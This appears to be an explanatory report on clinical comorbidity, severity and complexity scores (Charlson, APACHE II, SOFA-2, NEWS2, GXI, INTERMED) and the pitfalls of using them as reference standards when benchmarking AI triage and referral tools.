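Charlson's team read patients' charts. That would take too long in a study of a million people, so most researchers now use billing records, in which hospitals list each diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases. A program searches each patient's record for the codes that match each condition in the index, then adds up the points for the conditions it finds.

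Scoring comorbidity from billing records is fast but misses some conditions. Charlson and colleagues cite a review of seven papers in which scores from billing records were about one point lower than scores from charts. Hall and colleagues estimate that one point is equivalent to about ten years of age. Another option is to ask patients, and several studies found that their reports closely matched their charts. However, among 520 emergency department patients, self-reports agreed poorly with a year of billing records, which matters for any tool that has to rely on what a person types in.

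Researchers can also infer diseases from dispensed drugs. *Considerations for selecting and implementing comorbidity indices when using secondary data sources* (Soos, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chronic Disease Score, which counts an adult as having one of 17 chronic diseases if a pharmacy dispensed any drug from the matching class within a year. A later, related index, RxRisk-V, covers 45 disease categories. Pharmacy records are usually more complete than lists of diagnoses, but they miss diseases that have no drug treatment and patients who never collect their prescriptions. Some drugs also treat more than one disease. According to Soos and colleagues, indices based on diagnoses often predict better.

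A comorbidity index can combine diagnosis codes with prescription records. *Relative effectiveness of high-dose versus standard-dose influenza vaccine against hospitalizations and mortality*, an analysis of a Danish trial, computes Charlson scores from up to ten years of diagnosis codes. One version of the score gives a point for diabetes to anyone who had claimed a diabetes prescription.

Those ten years are the look-back period, the time before the visit in which a researcher searches for diagnoses. Searching further back turns up more diseases, including some that have resolved or that a doctor suspected and then ruled out. Researchers disagree about how much this improves prediction. In *Performance of Different Lookback Periods and Sources of Information*, a study of US Medicare claims, adding earlier hospital stays and outpatient visits raised the AUROC for death within a year from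 0.702 to 0.741. Soos and colleagues found no meaningful gain for short-term outcomes such as death in hospital, and inconsistent gains for death within a year. They recommend a one-year look-back for outcomes more than a year away, and otherwise consider the diagnoses from the hospital stay itself sufficient.

That advice suits a researcher who works after the patient has gone home. A triage tool is used before the stay begins, so it has no diagnoses from that stay, only earlier records and what the patient says.

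### Diagnoses made too late

A hospital completes its list of diagnoses at discharge. Suppose a woman arrives with pneumonia, is transferred to intensive care on day three when her kidneys fail, and dies on day six. If a researcher counts the kidney failure code in her record as a comorbidity, the index will appear to have predicted, when she arrived, that she would die, even though nobody could have known about the kidney failure then.

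Iezzoni, Ash and Shwartz (1998) compared two severity measures in heart bypass patients. The one based on discharge codes predicted deaths with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, while the one based on clinical findings reached 0.73. They suspected that the code-based measure did better because some codes recorded life-threatening complications that arose after the operation.

The Elixhauser measure is more affected by this problem than the Charlson index because it includes electrolyte disturbances and clotting problems, which often develop in hospital. In a study of 4,833 heart attack patients, the Elixhauser conditions reached 0.793 and the Charlson conditions 0.704. Charlson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to conditions that developed in hospital. They are defending their own index, but another Canadian comparison they cite supports their explanation. When it used conditions present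 at admission, the two measures performed almost equally (0.854 and 0.845), though its patients had many different illnesses.

The error doesn't always matter much. Soos and colleagues cite one study in which removing complications made no clear difference, and another in which it made a clear difference in only one comparison. The effect depends on how common complications are among the patients.

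The cleanest remedy is for hospitals to record which diagnoses a patient already had on arrival, as Canadian hospitals do. Where that information is missing, many researchers use a rule that *The predictability of claim-data-based comorbidity-adjusted models could be improved* attributes to Deyo, who adapted the Charlson index to billing codes. The rule counts chronic diseases automatically, but counts a condition that might be new only if it also appears in the patient's earlier records.

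### Diseases that seem to protect

Several chronic conditions are associated with a lower risk of death in the short term. In the Swiss data, deficiency anaemia has a weight of −7 points, and even high blood pressure has a negative weight. Van Walraven's weights include −4 for obesity and −3 for depression.

The effect can be large. Vaughan-Sarrazin, Lu and Cram (2011) studied Medicare patients aged 65 or over who had had a heart attack. In 1994, patients with at least one of these "paradoxical" conditions recorded had 31% lower odds of dying within 30 days than patients with none. By 2005, their odds were 46% lower.

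Some researchers think part of the effect is real. Doctors may watch patients with a known chronic disease more closely and treat them earlier, and these patients may take their drugs and keep appointments more reliably. The other main explanation is incomplete coding. When a patient has a heart attack, pneumonia and failing kidneys, whoever fills in the record has less room or reason to add high blood pressure. Sharma and colleagues think their negative weights may be artefacts for this reason.

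An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A hospital treats 1,000 mildly ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 1,000 severely ill patients, of whom 20% die. Half of each group has high blood pressure, which makes no difference to survival. The coders record it for 400 of the 500 mildly ill patients who have it, but for only 100 of the 500 severely ill. Of the 500 patients with the code, 28 die (5.6%). Of the 1,500 without it, 192 die (12.8%). High blood pressure therefore seems to halve the risk of death. Adjusting for the patients' other coded diagnoses would remove this effect only to the extent that those codes reflect how ill the patients were.

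Coding probably explains much of the heart attack result too. The share of patients with a recorded paradoxical condition rose by 24% over the eleven years. Coding habits can change that fast, but obesity or anaemia is unlikely to have become much more protective in that time. However, Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues saw a different set of paradoxical conditions in bypass patients and, according to Soos and colleagues, concluded that the causes may vary.

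Charlson's method never allowed negative weights. Soos and colleagues recommend keeping them for outcomes within 30 days, since they can improve prediction. This is reasonable for comparing hospitals' death rates after the fact, when a code for obesity is also a sign that the coder had nothing more serious to record. At triage there is no such sign. If the patient with 15 points on van Walraven's score also has obesity and depression, his score drops to 8, but his risk while he waits is no lower.

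### How well the indices predict

Soos and colleagues conclude that no index is consistently the best and that differences within a given setting are often modest. Their review is narrative and does not pool results, but the Swiss data illustrate the size of the differences. A model with only age, sex and type of hospital predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.757. Adding a comorbidity index raised this by at least 0.093, to 0.850 with the Charlson score, 0.863 with van Walraven's score and 0.867 with the new Swiss weights. The three indices differed from each other by at most 0.017.

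Two indices can be similarly accurate across a population and still disagree about a given patient. Charlson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the Charlson and Elixhauser measures in lung cancer patients, but only about 0.4 in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Two people with the same score can also have entirely different diseases.

Comorbidity indices also perform worse on patients and outcomes they weren't built for. Aoyama and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.578 for the Charlson index in predicting organ injury or death around childbirth, only slightly better than chance. This isn't surprising, as few pregnant women have the diseases found in the 1984 medical inpatients used to build the index. In trauma and intensive care, scores built for those settings usually predict death better than comorbidity indices do.

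Soos and colleagues found that the indices consistently predict readmission poorly. They suggest that the lists may lack conditions that affect readmission, or that comorbidity may both raise and lower the chance of it. Patients who die can't be readmitted, so the sickest may not be counted. Readmission presumably also depends on things that diagnosis codes don't record, such as who is at home to help.

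### What a mortality index means for a queue

The Charlson weights contain little information about urgency, partly by design. Charlson and colleagues explain that the original study controlled for severity of illness when estimating each disease's effect on one-year mortality, to separate the effect of chronic diseases from that of whatever had brought the patient in. Hall and colleagues also note that the index is worse at predicting outcomes within six months, and a triage nurse is concerned with the next few minutes or hours.

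A patient's long-term risk of death can differ greatly from their immediate risk. Among the patients discharged from the emergency department with a Charlson score of 5 or more, 40% died within a year, although doctors had judged all of them fit to leave. The 20-year-old with anaphylaxis scores 0. Her predicted chance of surviving ten years is 98%, but she could die within minutes without treatment.

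Adding up diseases also leaves out how they interact with the complaint. Non-metastatic cancer adds 2 points whether the patient comes in with a fever or a sprained wrist. On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a fever during chemotherapy is level 2, while the sprained wrist is usually level 4.

Comorbidity can still help in judging danger when it is considered together with the present illness. Charlson and colleagues cite a study of 52,187 emergency patients with suspected infection, in which adding the Charlson index to an organ failure score improved the prediction of death in hospital. A high score may also be a reason to reassess a patient the nurse has placed at level 4, since undertriage is more common among people with many diseases. But it can't justify a more urgent level by itself, and a low score is no reason to let anyone wait.

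## How severity of illness is scored

Severity scores grade the illness that brought the patient in, which a comorbidity index leaves out. They do this mostly by measuring how far vital signs and blood tests have moved from normal. The scores become available at different times. A nurse can work out an early warning score at the bedside in minutes, while the best-known intensive care score needs a full day of readings. Scores based on discharge codes can't be calculated until the patient has gone home or died.

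### APACHE II

Knaus, Draper and colleagues introduced the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II in *APACHE II* (1985), using 5,815 intensive care admissions at 13 hospitals. Newer versions exist, but researchers still use this one widely, according to *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*.

The APACHE II score runs from 0 to 71. Up to 60 points come from 12 measurements, each taken at its worst value in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Age contributes up to 6 points, and severe long-term organ failure or a weakened immune system contributes up to 5. Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* lists the points for each range of values.

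Take the 45-year-old with pneumonia who is on a ventilator, and suppose these were her worst readings on the first day:

| Item | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 39.2°C | 3 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 62 mmHg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 125 per minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 36 per minute | 3 |
| Oxygen gap between lungs and blood | 380 mmHg | 3 |
| Acidity of the blood (pH) | 7.30 | 2 |
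| White blood cells | 18,000 per mm³ | 1 |
| Sodium, potassium, creatinine, haematocrit, coma score | normal | 0 |
| Age | 45 | 2 |
| Long-term organ failure | none | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A logistic formula turns the score into a risk of dying in hospital. ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* gives it as:

x = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + diagnosis weight

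risk of death = e^x / (1 + e^x)

She has had no surgery, and the weight for a respiratory infection is 0. So x = −3.517 + 0.146 × 18 = −0.889, and her risk is 0.411 / 1.411, or 29%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by e^0.146, or about 1.16.

The diagnosis can affect the risk more than the points do. CCMDB's *APACHE II DX categories* gives a drug overdose a weight of −3.353. A patient with an overdose and the same 18 points has a risk of 1.4%, presumably because the body often recovers once the drug wears off. A researcher who compares two groups only by their average APACHE II score could treat groups with very different risks as equally ill.

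The formula can also score a long-standing abnormality as if it were new. If the 66-year-old man on dialysis went into intensive care with a chest infection, he would get 5 points for age, 5 for dialysis and probably 4 for creatinine, which is usually high in dialysis patients. Those points give a 19% predicted risk of death before any are added for the effects of the infection. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Intensive Care Unit Scoring Systems' Performance* reports that in studies of patients with end-stage kidney disease, actual deaths were between 48% and 92% of the number APACHE II predicted.

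The AUROC in the original data was 0.863. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers tested the formula on the same patients they had used to build it.

### SOFA and its 2025 revision

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. Intensive care doctors repeat it daily to follow a patient's course. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. Higher scores are nonetheless associated with higher death rates.

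*The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* sets out the original thresholds. The woman with pneumonia gets 3 points for her lungs because she is on a ventilator and the ratio of oxygen in her blood to oxygen in the air she breathes is 150. She gets 3 more for her circulation because she needs a low dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Her platelet count of 130 adds 1, for a total of 7 out of 24.

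The score dates from the 1990s, and treatment has changed since. An international task force published a revision, SOFA-2, in October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues) draws on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. Patients died in the unit in 8.1% of admissions. The first-day SOFA-2 score predicted those deaths with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.77 for the old score. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.76 to 0.81 and 0.74 to 0.81), so better prediction is a weak reason to switch. A stronger reason is that the new definitions cover treatments the old ones left out.

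The task force had also hoped to score the gut and the immune system, but left both out. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* that the data were insufficient, or that the available measurements were too complex, did not capture organ failure well or did not predict death. The omission was reasonable, but a patient whose bowel has stopped working gets no points until another organ fails.

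Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, calculated the original SOFA score and SOFA-2 for 29,820 admissions to four Swedish units. On the first day, SOFA-2 was lower than the original score for 60.2% of patients, higher for 15.3% and the same for only 24.5%. Yet the AUROC for death within 30 days was similar, at 0.81 for SOFA-2 and 0.80 for the original.

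The changes mostly went in the right direction, since 20.3% of the patients whose score rose died, compared with 12.8% of those whose score fell. But a researcher who defines severe illness as "SOFA of 6 or more" will select different patients depending on which version they use. Lobo and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate both versions for a while, because the standard definition of sepsis and the entry rules of many trials rely on the old version.

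Performance also depends on the patients being scored. Helleberg and colleagues found that SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.81 in trauma patients but 0.72 in patients with sepsis, who were older and had more comorbidity. Among patients who scored 10 or more on the old SOFA, the AUROC of SOFA-2 was only 0.62. Most of the overall AUROC therefore comes from separating moderately ill patients from very ill ones, which is easier than predicting which very ill patients will die.

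### NEWS2 at the bedside

Hospital wards need something quicker. Britain's Royal College of Physicians designed the National Early Warning Score to detect patients who are deteriorating, and the current version, NEWS2, dates from 2017. According to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, ambulance services and acute hospitals in England must use it. It needs no blood tests. The nurse adds up the points in this table, adapted from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

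| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
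| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused or less than fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) recommends a response to each total. At 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and repeats the readings at least every four to six hours. At 5 or 6, readings are hourly and a clinician trained in acute illness must see the patient urgently. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, which should consider moving the patient to a higher-dependency unit. A patient who scores 3 on any single measurement needs hourly readings and a medical review, even if the total is below 5.

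Soon after she arrives, the 20-year-old with the swollen lips might have 22 breaths per minute (2 points), a pulse of 108 (1 point) and otherwise normal readings, for a total of 3. On that score alone, staff could wait four hours to take her next readings, although she is level 1 on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) guards against this by saying that concern about a patient always overrides the score. But a researcher who uses NEWS2 as the reference standard has only the score, and would mark a tool wrong for sending her to be treated immediately.

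NEWS2 adds no points for age or comorbidity. The working party doubted that an arbitrary weight for age was justified, and reasoned that the effects of other diseases should show up in the vital signs. It also excluded children under 16 and pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness, and advised caution in patients with spinal cord injuries. A benchmark that applies NEWS2 to every patient in an emergency department would therefore include people the score was not designed for.

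In *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*, a total score of 5 or more identified 61.9% of the patients who died within a day, but also flagged 24% of those who survived. Of the patients who scored below 5, 99.7% survived the day, but the paper's figures imply that about 99.4% of all patients did.

The Royal College of Physicians wrote in 2017 that evidence was beginning to emerge that early warning scores save lives. But *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit. A score can predict deterioration accurately and still not help if the nurse already knew the patient was getting worse or if nobody was free to respond.

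### Severity from discharge codes

Software can also rate severity from the discharge codes that researchers use for comorbidity indices. *How Severity Measures Rate Hospitalized Patients* (Hughes, Iezzoni and colleagues, 1996) compared nine severity systems, six that used diagnosis codes and three that used information from charts, on the same five patients from Beth Israel Hospital in Boston. Most of the systems were commercial products, so their vendors rated the patients. The researchers calculated APACHE II and a version of the Charlson index themselves.

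The table shows some of the results. Disease Staging and Patient Management Categories (PMC) use codes, while MedisGroups and APACHE II use charts. The MedisGroups figures are for the time of admission.

| Patient | Disease Staging, risk of death | MedisGroups, risk of death | PMC severity, 1–7 | APACHE II score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 75, pneumonia | 22% | 3% | 6 | 10 | Went home on day 10 |
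| Woman, 45, heart attack and cardiac arrest | 21% | 29% | 5 | 26 | Died three hours after admission |
| Man, 59, heart attack | 33% | 20% | 5 | 8 | Died on day 11 of a clot in the lungs |
| Woman, 81, broken hip | 28% | 1% | 7 | 7 | Died on day 12 after complications |
| Woman, 54, advanced bone marrow cancer and pneumonia | 5% | 13% | 4 | 10 | Died on day 6 |

Among the ten possible pairs of five patients, Disease Staging and MedisGroups rank the same patient as being at greater risk in only four, fewer than the five expected by chance.

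The woman with the broken hip shows why. She was fairly stable when she arrived, so the chart-based systems rated her low. After surgery she developed a severe infection and her lungs failed. Codes for complications like these can raise a patient's score on comorbidity indices, and here they raised her PMC rating to the top of the scale. If poor care caused the complications, that would be hard to see from the rating, because she would seem to have been gravely ill from the start. A triage nurse who had correctly judged her stable would also look negligent.

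Other differences come from coding. The woman with pneumonia was never in distress, but she had a code for septicaemia, which raised most of her code-based ratings. The woman with bone marrow cancer had septicaemia and septic shock, but the hospital left out both codes. Adding them would have moved her from 4 to 7 on the PMC scale.

Systems also disagree because they define severity differently. One code-based system, the Acuity Index Method, predicts length of stay. It gave the woman with the cardiac arrest 2 out of 5, which accurately predicted her very short stay.

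Hughes and colleagues picked these patients to illustrate the differences, so the table cannot show how often the systems disagree across a whole hospital. *A Comparison of Administrative and Physiologic Predictive Models* compares predictions for 556 patients from two US intensive care units. A model based on administrative data predicted that 15.3% would die (85 patients), and one based on physiology predicted 24.6% (137 patients). If 100 patients had died, the units would have looked worse than expected under the first model and much better than expected under the second. The two models' predictions for individual patients were only loosely related (r² of 0.297).

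Hughes and colleagues therefore advise physicians to start with what the score will be used for. Codes for the whole stay help explain costs, because complications add to costs whoever caused them, but judging care requires knowing the patient's condition on admission. They also suggest that a hospital have vendors and its own physicians separately rate some of its cases, then compare the ratings. This is also good advice for anyone choosing a reference standard for an AI system, because it could reveal before the test that the scoring system rates the woman with the broken hip as one of the sickest patients in the building.

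### Why old scores overstate risk

A formula like APACHE II's reflects the care that patients received when researchers collected the data. As care changes, the predicted risks can stop matching actual death rates, which is called calibration drift. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, so 200 of them would have died in the hospitals that supplied the data. Treatment improves over the next decade, and now only 150 die. The formula may still rank patients just as well, but it now overstates the average risk by a third.

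Hospitals are usually compared using the standardised mortality ratio, which is actual deaths divided by expected deaths. In this example the ratio is 0.75 at every hospital that has improved only as much as hospitals in general. If one of them installed an AI triage tool during those ten years, it could mistakenly credit the tool with saving 50 lives.

An early American study shows how hard such a ratio is to interpret. *Severity of illness* (Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues, 1991) applied APACHE II to 613 patients in a surgical intensive care unit at the Cleveland Clinic in 1987 and 1988. The formula predicted 140 deaths and 96 patients died, a ratio of 0.68. The gap was widest for patients with a predicted risk below 10%, among whom 3 died instead of the expected 13. Good care, an ageing formula or an unusual group of patients could each explain the gap. Nearly half the patients came from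 vascular surgery, while APACHE II was developed with a broader mix of patients from 13 hospitals.

Drift is easier to distinguish from the quality of care at one hospital when the evidence comes from many hospitals. Zimmerman and colleagues (2013) cite a 13.4% fall in deaths among intensive care patients in England between 1998 and 2006, and report that studies have repeatedly found that older models predict too many deaths in recent patients. They call this pattern "model fade".

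Scores can also drift toward underestimating deaths. In *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version*, the standard SAPS 3 equation underestimated deaths in Brazilian and Uruguayan intensive care units. *Consumption-like Thrombocytopenia Phenotype Predicts ICU Mortality* applied the 1985 APACHE II formula to 2,188 patients and found that 44.4% died, compared with a predicted 37.5%. Most of the excess was among patients with active cancer, who died at 1.49 times the predicted rate, compared with 1.06 times for the rest. The mix of patients can outweigh the effect of forty years of medical progress, so researchers have to check an old score on current local patients before correcting it.

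The usual remedy is to refit the formula. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* describes how researchers using the Dutch national registry adjust APACHE IV for each calendar year to compare each unit with others in the same year. But the national average then comes out close to 1 every year, whether care across the country has improved or worsened.

### When treatment counts as illness

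The woman with pneumonia got 3 SOFA points for her circulation because her doctors gave her noradrenaline. If they had given her fluids and accepted a slightly low blood pressure for another hour, she would have got 1 point. Her total would have been 5 instead of 7, even though her lungs and infection were the same.

Counting noradrenaline makes sense because it may bring the patient's blood pressure back to normal, and a score based on blood pressure alone would then give her 0 points while she depended on an infusion to stay alive. But counting it makes the score depend partly on when doctors choose to start the drug. A unit that uses vasopressors early will seem to have sicker patients, and therefore more expected deaths, than a unit that waits.

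Sedation causes a similar problem in APACHE II. Doctors often sedate patients on ventilators, and a deeply sedated patient can have the lowest possible coma score, 3 instead of 15. Using that score would add 12 points to the pneumonia patient's 18 and raise her predicted risk from 29% to 70%. Lockrem and colleagues avoided this by estimating what each patient's coma score would have been without the drugs. They warned that skipping this step would make a unit's results look better than they were.

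A harmful treatment can improve a patient's score. Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make this dangerously worse. On the original NEWS, such a patient with an oxygen saturation of 91% without supplemental oxygen got 3 points. Giving oxygen that raised the saturation to 97% reduced the total to 2, with both points for receiving oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians heard from users that the score could encourage staff to give oxygen inappropriately, and added a second saturation scale to NEWS2 for patients with this condition. On the new scale, the same patient scores 0 at 91% without oxygen and 5 at 97% with it.

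A severity score also depends on which tests doctors order. On the first day, 27.7% of the Swedish patients had no liver result, and Helleberg and colleagues followed the usual practice of treating a missing result as normal. A patient whose doctor orders no bilirubin test therefore gets 0 points for the liver, even if the liver is failing.

SOFA-2 counts more treatments than the original, including high-flow oxygen through the nose, heart-lung support machines and drugs for delirium. It also offers other ways to score patients who can't have a treatment, shouldn't have it or refuse it. For example, a patient who needs dialysis can get the points for it in a hospital that has none. A 90-year-old who declined a ventilator could get no more than 2 points for the lungs on the old score, even while dying of respiratory failure, but on SOFA-2 the oxygen level alone can put the patient in the highest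 categories.

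## Patient complexity and the decision to refer

The number of diseases a patient has is a poor guide to how complex the patient is. A patient with well-controlled diabetes, high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid may want only a repeat prescription from a family doctor. A patient with only asthma can take far more work if she shares no language with the doctor and can't afford her inhaler. *Definition of patient complexity in adults* (Nicolaus, Crelier and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same contrast to explain why counting diseases is a poor measure of complexity.

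Researchers designed complexity measures to capture that extra work. The measures leave out most of what makes a referral right or wrong, so they can only partly benchmark AI systems that sort referrals. They are still relevant because doctors often refer the patients they find hardest to manage.

### What a disease count hides

A single count of a patient's conditions can conceal two opposite effects. In *Contrasting Effects of Geriatric Versus General Medical Multimorbidity*, Min, Kerr and colleagues (2014) studied 644 people aged 75 or over at two large Californian medical practices, all of whom had reported symptoms involving falls, bladder control or memory. The researchers counted six general medical conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and six geriatric ones, such as dementia and falls. For each person, they also worked out which of 65 recommended steps of care applied and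 what share of those the doctors had carried out in a year.

With all 12 conditions in one count, each extra condition was associated with 1.5 percentage points more of the recommended care. That count explained only 2% of the variation between patients, while separate counts of medical and geriatric conditions explained 14%. After adjustment for age, sex, number of visits and other factors, each extra medical condition was associated with 3.2 points more of the recommended care and each extra geriatric condition with 4.9 points less. A patient with three medical conditions would therefore receive about 24 points more of the recommended care than a patient with three geriatric conditions. The two counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so a doctor could not guess one from the other.

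Part of the geriatric effect arises because a patient with a condition such as dementia qualifies for more of the steps that doctors usually miss. Doctors carried out 73% of the medical steps on average but only 41% of the geriatric ones. However, scores for medical care alone also fell by 2.3 points for each geriatric condition, so patients with falls and memory problems seem to get worse care for illnesses such as heart disease too.

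### Eighty-three articles and no shared definition

Nicolaus and colleagues found 83 articles published between 1995 and 2020 that defined patient complexity in adults. Thirty (36%) used medical facts alone, and the other 53 (64%) included factors such as income, behaviour or family support.

The medical definitions of complexity alone vary a great deal. Some require two chronic diseases, others require three diseases in three different body systems, and one study counts anyone who takes at least seven drugs as complex. Six articles use the Charlson index, but with different cut-offs. One broader definition describes complexity as the gap between what a person needs and what the health service can provide. Another relies on a Danish deprivation index that contains only social and economic facts.

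Researchers also disagree about whether a given disease makes a patient more or less complex. Several authors treat diabetes as adding to complexity. Another argues that it may reduce complexity, because doctors follow diabetic patients closely and so keep their other conditions under better control.

Care programmes are no more consistent. *Measuring complexity* (Bossley and Imbeah, 2020) lists the rules that US programmes use to choose patients for extra help. The Camden Coalition requires two or more chronic conditions plus two or more barriers, such as unstable housing, active drug use or taking at least five medications. The 66-year-old man on dialysis would qualify if he takes five medications and has nobody at home to help him. He would probably also qualify at the Everett Clinic, which looks for patients with high costs, because dialysis is expensive. Genesys HealthWorks looks for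 patients of intermediate cost, "not the highest", and might turn him away because his costs are too high. Whether an AI system would be right to label him complex therefore depends on the programme.

### Scoring the work instead of the disease

In *When Comorbidity, Aging, and Complexity of Primary Care Meet*, Min, Wenger and colleagues (2013) built the Geriatric CompleXity of Care Index (GXI) to measure a doctor's workload more directly. They divided 32 medical, geriatric and psychosocial conditions by severity into 117 items, and a panel of clinicians rated how much harder each item makes primary care to provide. The ratings reflect clinicians' opinions about effort, whereas the Charlson weights are based on mortality.

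The researchers tested the index in the same Californian project, again with 644 people aged 75 or over, and compared the fifth of patients with the highest scores with the fifth with the lowest:

| Over one year | Highest fifth | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care visits | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Specialist visits | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Patients on 14 or more medications | 14.3% | 0% |
| Recommended steps of care that applied | 33 | 25 |

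Min and colleagues also compared the GXI with a simple disease count, the Charlson index and the disease categories that Medicare uses to set payments. Of the four, the GXI best predicted primary care visits, heavy medication use and the number of recommended steps. They do not say that it best predicted specialist visits, loss of function or survival, although they recorded all three.

This is decent evidence that the GXI tracks a family doctor's workload, but the test favoured it in two ways. A recommended step applies to a patient largely because they have the matching condition, so an index with more conditions will tend to predict the number of steps. The project had also recruited only people with symptoms of common geriatric problems, which the Charlson index mostly leaves out. The GXI's lead might be smaller among 50-year-olds, or even among healthier 80-year-olds.

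Nicolaus and colleagues consider INTERMED probably the best-studied instrument for adults of any age, and 22 of the 83 articles they reviewed used it. A clinician interviews the patient and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 3. The items cover past, present and likely future biological, psychological and social problems, and the patient's dealings with the health service over the same periods. A total above 20 out of 60 usually indicates complexity, although some studies also include a score of 20.

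A man with severe diabetes, untreated depression and an eviction notice could score above 20 points on INTERMED with only one physical disease. INTERMED requires an interview, however, and *Clinical Variables Associated with Physician-Driven Inclusion in a Special Management Program* describes it as valid but cumbersome in practice. Researchers in Madrid tried to avoid that burden in *HealthCare Complexity Index (HCIn)*, which computes a score from 0 to 100 from 27 variables in routine electronic records. An expert panel chose the variables, including social and functional ones. The score needs no extra interview, but it can use only what is already in the records, which may not include an eviction notice.

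### Patients whom doctors call complex

Another way to identify complex patients is to ask their doctors. Nicolaus and colleagues summarise a study by Grant and colleagues (2011), in which 40 US primary care physicians each reviewed 120 of their own patients and marked the complex ones. The physicians' judgements had little correlation with standard comorbidity scales.

The physicians judged complexity partly by factors that the scales leave out. They called a patient complex when decisions and care were "not routine" and the patient needed more of their time to reach the same standard of care as others. Their reasons fell into four groups: coordinating care, the patient's own characteristics, mental health, and social and economic circumstances. For example, if a woman's three specialists keep prescribing conflicting drugs, a comorbidity scale counts her three diseases but not the phone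 calls her family doctor has to make after every new prescription.

For an AI system that has to find patients who need more of a doctor's time, these marks are a better reference standard than a Charlson score. But they also partly reflect the doctor. A physician who speaks Portuguese won't find a patient complex for speaking only Portuguese, and one who works with a social worker may find housing problems easier to handle. *What makes patients in primary care complex?* found that complexity depends on the clinician's expertise and on how the practice and the health system work. A model trained on one clinic's marks could therefore fail at another clinic even if the patients were identical. The primary care staff in that study did not expect much from measuring tools and preferred to share knowledge among colleagues.

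### Eight definitions tested against heavy use of care

Hospitals can avoid these judgements by checking which patients later use a lot of care. *Best Definitions of Multimorbidity to Identify Patients* (2020) tested eight definitions of multimorbidity this way, using records of 147,806 medical inpatients from 11 hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Israel. Multimorbidity means having several diseases at once, with none treated as the main one. A patient counted as a heavy user if they returned to hospital within 30 days or had a stay in the longest quarter for their country.

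None of the definitions performed well, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.71 in the validation group. The top four performed about equally. One of them was simply the number of conditions, which the researchers suggest may be the easiest to use.

The researchers had also set a cut-off meant to give a specificity of at least 60%. In the validation group it gave only 50% to 53%, with a sensitivity of 65% to 79%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients will be heavy users. A definition with 70% sensitivity and 50% specificity flags 210 of them, along with 350 of the other 700. More than half of all patients would be flagged, and most of those flagged would not be heavy users.

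A plain count did as well as any other definition in the study, although many researchers reject counts. However, all eight definitions came from diagnosis codes, so the study could not show whether information about mood, mobility or money would have helped. Heavy use of care also differs from complexity. For example, a patient who recovers in four days and then waits two weeks for a nursing home place has a long stay, but the care itself may have been simple.

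### What makes a referral correct

A referral involves four decisions, and getting even one wrong can harm the patient. The doctor must decide whether the patient needs a specialist, which kind, how soon, and which tests or treatments should come first.

A 74-year-old woman with a new headache and pain in her jaw when she chews may have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can blind a person within days. She needs to see a specialist urgently, in many places the same day. This is often a rheumatologist, or an eye doctor if her sight is already affected. Blood tests are useful, but her doctor should usually start steroids without waiting for a biopsy. Even if her doctor orders sensible tests and chooses the right department, she could lose her sight if the doctor waits a week for the results before referring her.

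Whether to refer also depends on the alternatives. Some health systems offer electronic consultations (eConsults). In an eConsult, a specialist reviews the case and answers the clinical question without a formal appointment (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). A family doctor with access to eConsults can keep a patient whom a doctor without them would have to send to a clinic, and both decisions can be right.

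Complexity measures help with parts of the first two decisions. A high INTERMED score suggests that a patient needs help from several professions, and its individual items give some indication of which ones. For example, a patient with mostly social problems may need a social worker more than a cardiologist. Nicolaus and colleagues describe a shorter measure related to INTERMED, the Patient Centered Assessment Method, meant to help staff refer patients who have several diseases along with psychological or social needs. A high GXI score might be a reason to choose one geriatrician over four organ specialists.

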